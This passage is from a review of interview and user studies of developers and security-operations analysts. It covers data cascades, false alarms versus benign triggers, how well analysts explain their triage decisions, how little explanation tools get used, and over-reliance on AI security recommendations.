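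When many examples share a fault, it makes more sense to look for what they have in common. Kowal and colleagues grouped training examples by the internal features they activated and found that removing a whole group could reduce or increase the unwanted trait. A company with good records can group its data by supplier, date or labelling team instead.

Suppose one team labelled 5% of the email filter's training messages, but 40 of the 100 messages with the highest scores for the blocked invoices. Only about 5 would be expected by chance. The company could then retrain the filter several times without the team's messages, and several times without the same number of randomly chosen messages. If the invoices get through only when the team's messages are removed, the team's data caused the fault.

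## Interviews and user studies with developers and security analysts

To trace blocked invoices to one labelling team, someone must notice that invoices are missing, and someone else must have recorded who labelled the training messages. Researchers have interviewed developers and security analysts about this kind of work more often than they have measured how well people do it.

### Data problems that surface late

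For *"Everyone Wants to Do the Model Work, Not the Data Work"*, Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people who build AI for high-stakes fields such as health and conservation in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. They found that 92% had experienced at least one *data cascade*, in which a problem with the data causes growing harm later on. They blame these cascades, which were often avoidable but hard to see at first, on working practices that undervalue data quality.

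The 92% is the share of developers who have had at least one cascade. A developer who has had one cascade in ten years counts the same as one who has them in every project, so the figure doesn't measure how often bad data makes a system fail.

People in security describe similar difficulties. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, in *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 people between November 2021 and September 2022 about tools that detect attacks. Seven were managers and only two were security analysts. One manager said it had taken a couple of years to build the data collection systems. A developer had recorded 30 days of normal activity as a baseline for an anomaly detector. This was longer than the team had expected to need, but the developer still thought the baseline could have been better. A 30-day baseline could miss a quarterly backup, for example.

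Interviewees also found rules quicker to repair than models. An engineer can add an exception to a rule, but a model must be retrained on many examples of the problem case. Rules can still be hard to understand. One manager described staff looking for the person who had written a rule to ask what it meant. A company should therefore record who wrote each rule and why.

### How analysts judge alarms

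A *security operations centre* is a team that monitors an organisation's networks and investigates alarms. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 2 disagreed. These answers don't give a false-positive rate, because people who see very different rates could all reasonably say "frequently". One respondent said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another said 50 in 200, a proportion 25 times as high.

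The 99% in the title comes from one lead analyst, who said that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives and that staff still had to look at them all. Other interviewees distinguished false alarms, where no security event has occurred, from *benign triggers*, where the tool correctly detects something the organisation has a legitimate reason to allow, such as an outdated version of Java that a company has decided to keep.

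Distinguishing false alarms from benign triggers helps trace failures, because a false alarm suggests a fault in the detector, while a benign trigger suggests that the detector lacks information about the organisation. For example, if a company's own security scan sets off an alarm, retraining the detector to ignore scans could hide an attacker's scan. Giving the detector a list of the company's own scanners would be safer.

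Some alarms are hard to classify. One customer apparently sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", and every sale set off an alarm because the same words can be a command to delete part of a database. The alarm could count as a benign trigger, because the rule matched exactly the text its author had specified, or as a false alarm, because nobody had sent the database a command.

Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers. Their evidence is weak because it consists of interviewees' impressions, including those of an incident responder at a different centre. Nobody checked this conclusion by classifying a sample of the lead analyst's alarms.

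The distinction between benign triggers and false positives might explain a disagreement with an earlier interview study, *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019). According to Alahmadi and colleagues, analysts in that study did not consider false positives a major problem. Analysts who don't count benign triggers as false positives would report far fewer false positives. Kokulu and colleagues also found that managers and analysts disagreed, so the answer may depend on whom researchers ask.

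Measurements are better evidence of how rare real attacks are. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of one large organisation that linked only about 0.01% of daily alerts to real attacks. This fits the base-rate argument, but other organisations may have very different rates.

#### Facts that the detector does not have

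Analysts often needed to know about the organisation to judge an alarm. One team investigated a surge of unusual network traffic, then learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. Another customer's network fell silent on a Friday because its staff did not work that day. In a third case, a large amount of data was going to an outside company that the customer had recently bought. An accurate explanation of the detector's decision would not have revealed any of these facts.

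Analysts' decisions also depend on their incentives. Some analysts who worked for outside contractors said they reported doubtful alarms to customers to be on the safe side. If a company trained a model on those decisions, the model would learn the contractor's caution along with the signs of an attack.

Most of the seven centres were in Britain and served the security industry, and senior staff passed on the invitations. Centres with serious problems may have been less willing to take part.

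### Right decisions with wrong reasons

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at one European security operations centre (SOC) six cases from the centre's past alarms, with 30 minutes to decide whether each was a real threat and explain why. The analysts had their usual tools but could not consult colleagues.

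| Case | Answer used for marking | Right decisions, out of 12 | Right decisions with a correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled security scan | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' network traffic | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's server | Real threat | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connection checks | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated packets from a Wi-Fi device | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
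| Malicious script | Real threat | 10 | 4 |

The analysts got 60 of 72 decisions right (83%). Moosmann and colleagues say that 22 of these came with a correct explanation, although their counts by case add up to 23. In the developer case, 11 analysts correctly dismissed the alarm, but only one identified why it was harmless. Some said they had judged by what felt normal.

An old ticket may record the right verdict with the wrong reason, and an engineer who relies on that reason to investigate a failure will look in the wrong place. Participants' confidence and experience were both poor indicators of whether their explanations were right. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning.

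The correct answer for one alarm is uncertain. Moosmann and colleagues marked the Windows checks as a false alarm, but in a footnote they call them a true alarm because the machine should never have produced that traffic. If the footnote is right, the nine analysts who dismissed the alarm were wrong and the other three were right, which would lower the total from 60 right decisions to 54, or 75%.

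The test may also underestimate what the analysts understood. They had about five minutes per case, and Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some may have known the reason but expressed it badly. Many complained that information was missing, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the centre's database of machines. Moosmann and colleagues recommend presenting this information more clearly, which seems sensible, but they did not test whether that would improve the explanations.

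Few studies have asked working analysts to justify their decisions about alarms. Moosmann and colleagues searched the literature and found only one earlier peer-reviewed study that had done so, with four participants.

### What developers and analysts want from explanations

Designers often add explanations in the hope that analysts will trust a detector more. *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) does this for a detector that looks for unusual chains of events on a computer, such as a web server opening a command shell. It highlights the events that contributed most to an alarm, which Dhanuka and Rastogi expect to improve trust and speed up analysts' decisions. They measured how well the explanations preserved the detector's decisions and how long they took to produce, about 3 to 5 seconds per event. These measurements don't show how analysts would use the explanations.

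Mink and colleagues asked their 18 interviewees about four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Thought it would help | Had come across it in their tools |
|---|---|---|
| Features that most affected the decision | 15 | 3 |
| The model's confidence | 14 | 7 |
| Similar past examples | 16 | 3 |
| Important events in the item's history | 16 | 4 |

Most of the approval was therefore for explanations that people had not used. Two interviewees thought none of the four would meet their needs.

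Ten interviewees wanted explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted them to understand the security event itself. One developer hoped that an expert could look at the highlighted features and say that the model had learned the wrong thing. A manager compared a machine-learning alarm to a car's "check engine" light. He wanted to know who was attacking, why, and which addresses to block.

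When a filter blocks an invoice, an explanation that highlights the words "payment due" might lead a developer to suspect that the training labels are wrong. An analyst deciding whether to release the message needs to know other things, such as whether the supplier is genuine and whether the company has paid it before.

Similar past examples could help with both jobs. One engineer said that if the model blocked a packet identical to one it had previously allowed, he would investigate both decisions, because the new one might be a mistake or the old one might have let an attack through.

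#### Explanations that analysts rarely opened

What people do can differ from what they say they want. Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues gave an explanation tool to a working team of 11 analysts and reported the results in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (2022). The team already used a classifier that labelled files as malicious or benign. The new tool used a form of SHAP to show which features had most influenced the label.

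Over 79 days (36 before the tool was introduced and 43 after), the classifier raised 2,834 alerts, and the analysts selected 17 for further investigation. They opened an older kind of explanation in 2 of the 9 investigations before the tool was introduced, and the new explanations in 2 of the 8 after.

Part of the problem was practical, because the explanations were in a separate program and some analysts had missed the training. But Nyre-Yu and colleagues concluded that they had also misunderstood the analysts' job, which was to decide whether a file was dangerous. Analysts could usually do that faster by looking at the file and other evidence than by studying explanations of one detector's output.

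The study has too few cases to show whether explanations helped. It also concentrated on the 17 investigations, so it would miss an analyst who used an explanation to dismiss one of the other 2,817 alerts. Nyre-Yu and colleagues say the tool did not improve the accuracy of decisions, but they report only whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not whether the analysts' decisions were correct. Only one of the 11 analysts completed the survey about trust.

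Nyre-Yu and colleagues then interviewed three people who maintained the team's models. Their job included looking for the classifier's wrong predictions, working out the correct labels and deciding whether to add the examples to the training data. All three wanted to see the model's confidence, which the tool did not show.

Explanations may therefore help reveal faults, as designers expect, but to the model's maintainers rather than to analysts. The three maintainers are too few to settle this, but the division of work suggests a sensible arrangement in which analysts see context about the alarm and have a quick way to report a doubtful decision, and maintainers receive those reports together with the technical explanation.

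### Trust, accuracy and wrong advice

One person interviewed by Mink and colleagues worried that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack. This is a form of *over-reliance*, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation in a simulated security dashboard. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 alerts that came with an AI recommendation, four in each style. Rajhans is a senior manager at Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor with a commercial interest in AI assistants that customers trust.

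| Style | Correct decisions | Trust, out of 100 | Mental workload, out of 100 | Time per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 54 | 38 | 18.4 seconds |
| Written reasons | 71% | 63 | 42 | 16.7 seconds |
| What would change the decision | 78% | 71 | 58 | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence, with reasons on request | 82% | 78 | 50 | 19.1 seconds |

The last two styles produced significantly more correct decisions than the first two, but the difference between 78% and 82% was not statistically significant. Each percentage is based on only 96 decisions, and Rajhans doesn't report separate results for the analysts and the students. Every participant saw some kind of explanation, so the study can't show whether explanations are better than a recommendation alone.

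Trust and accuracy rose together, but this does not show that trust was well calibrated, meaning high when the system is right and low when it is wrong. The score Rajhans calls "trust calibration" came from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the system, and Rajhans does not report how often the recommendations were wrong. If 13 of the 16 recommendations were right, someone who accepted them all without thinking would score 81%, almost the same as the best result in the table.

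Rajhans reports that novices trusted written reasons too much and sometimes accepted them uncritically. This is a warning sign, but the paper doesn't give the number of wrong recommendations they accepted. Participants changed their minds most often with the last style, in 23% of cases, but this isn't clearly a good sign, because the definition includes changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

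Nyre-Yu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a broader group of people, who often agreed with an AI's output regardless of what the explanation showed. Showing them more features made no significant difference. This suggests that explanations may fail to prevent over-reliance, but it doesn't show that they cause it. To test that, researchers would have to give people the same wrong recommendations with and without explanations.

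They would also have to report the results for wrong recommendations separately, because overall accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose analysts judge 100 alerts and the AI is right about 90.

| | Correct when the AI is right | Correct when the AI is wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 72 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 78 of 100 |
| With explanations | 81 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 85 of 100 |

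In this invented example, explanations raise overall accuracy by seven percentage points, but analysts accept six of the AI's ten mistakes instead of four. Developers most need to hear about those mistakes, but an analyst who accepts a wrong recommendation has no reason to report it.
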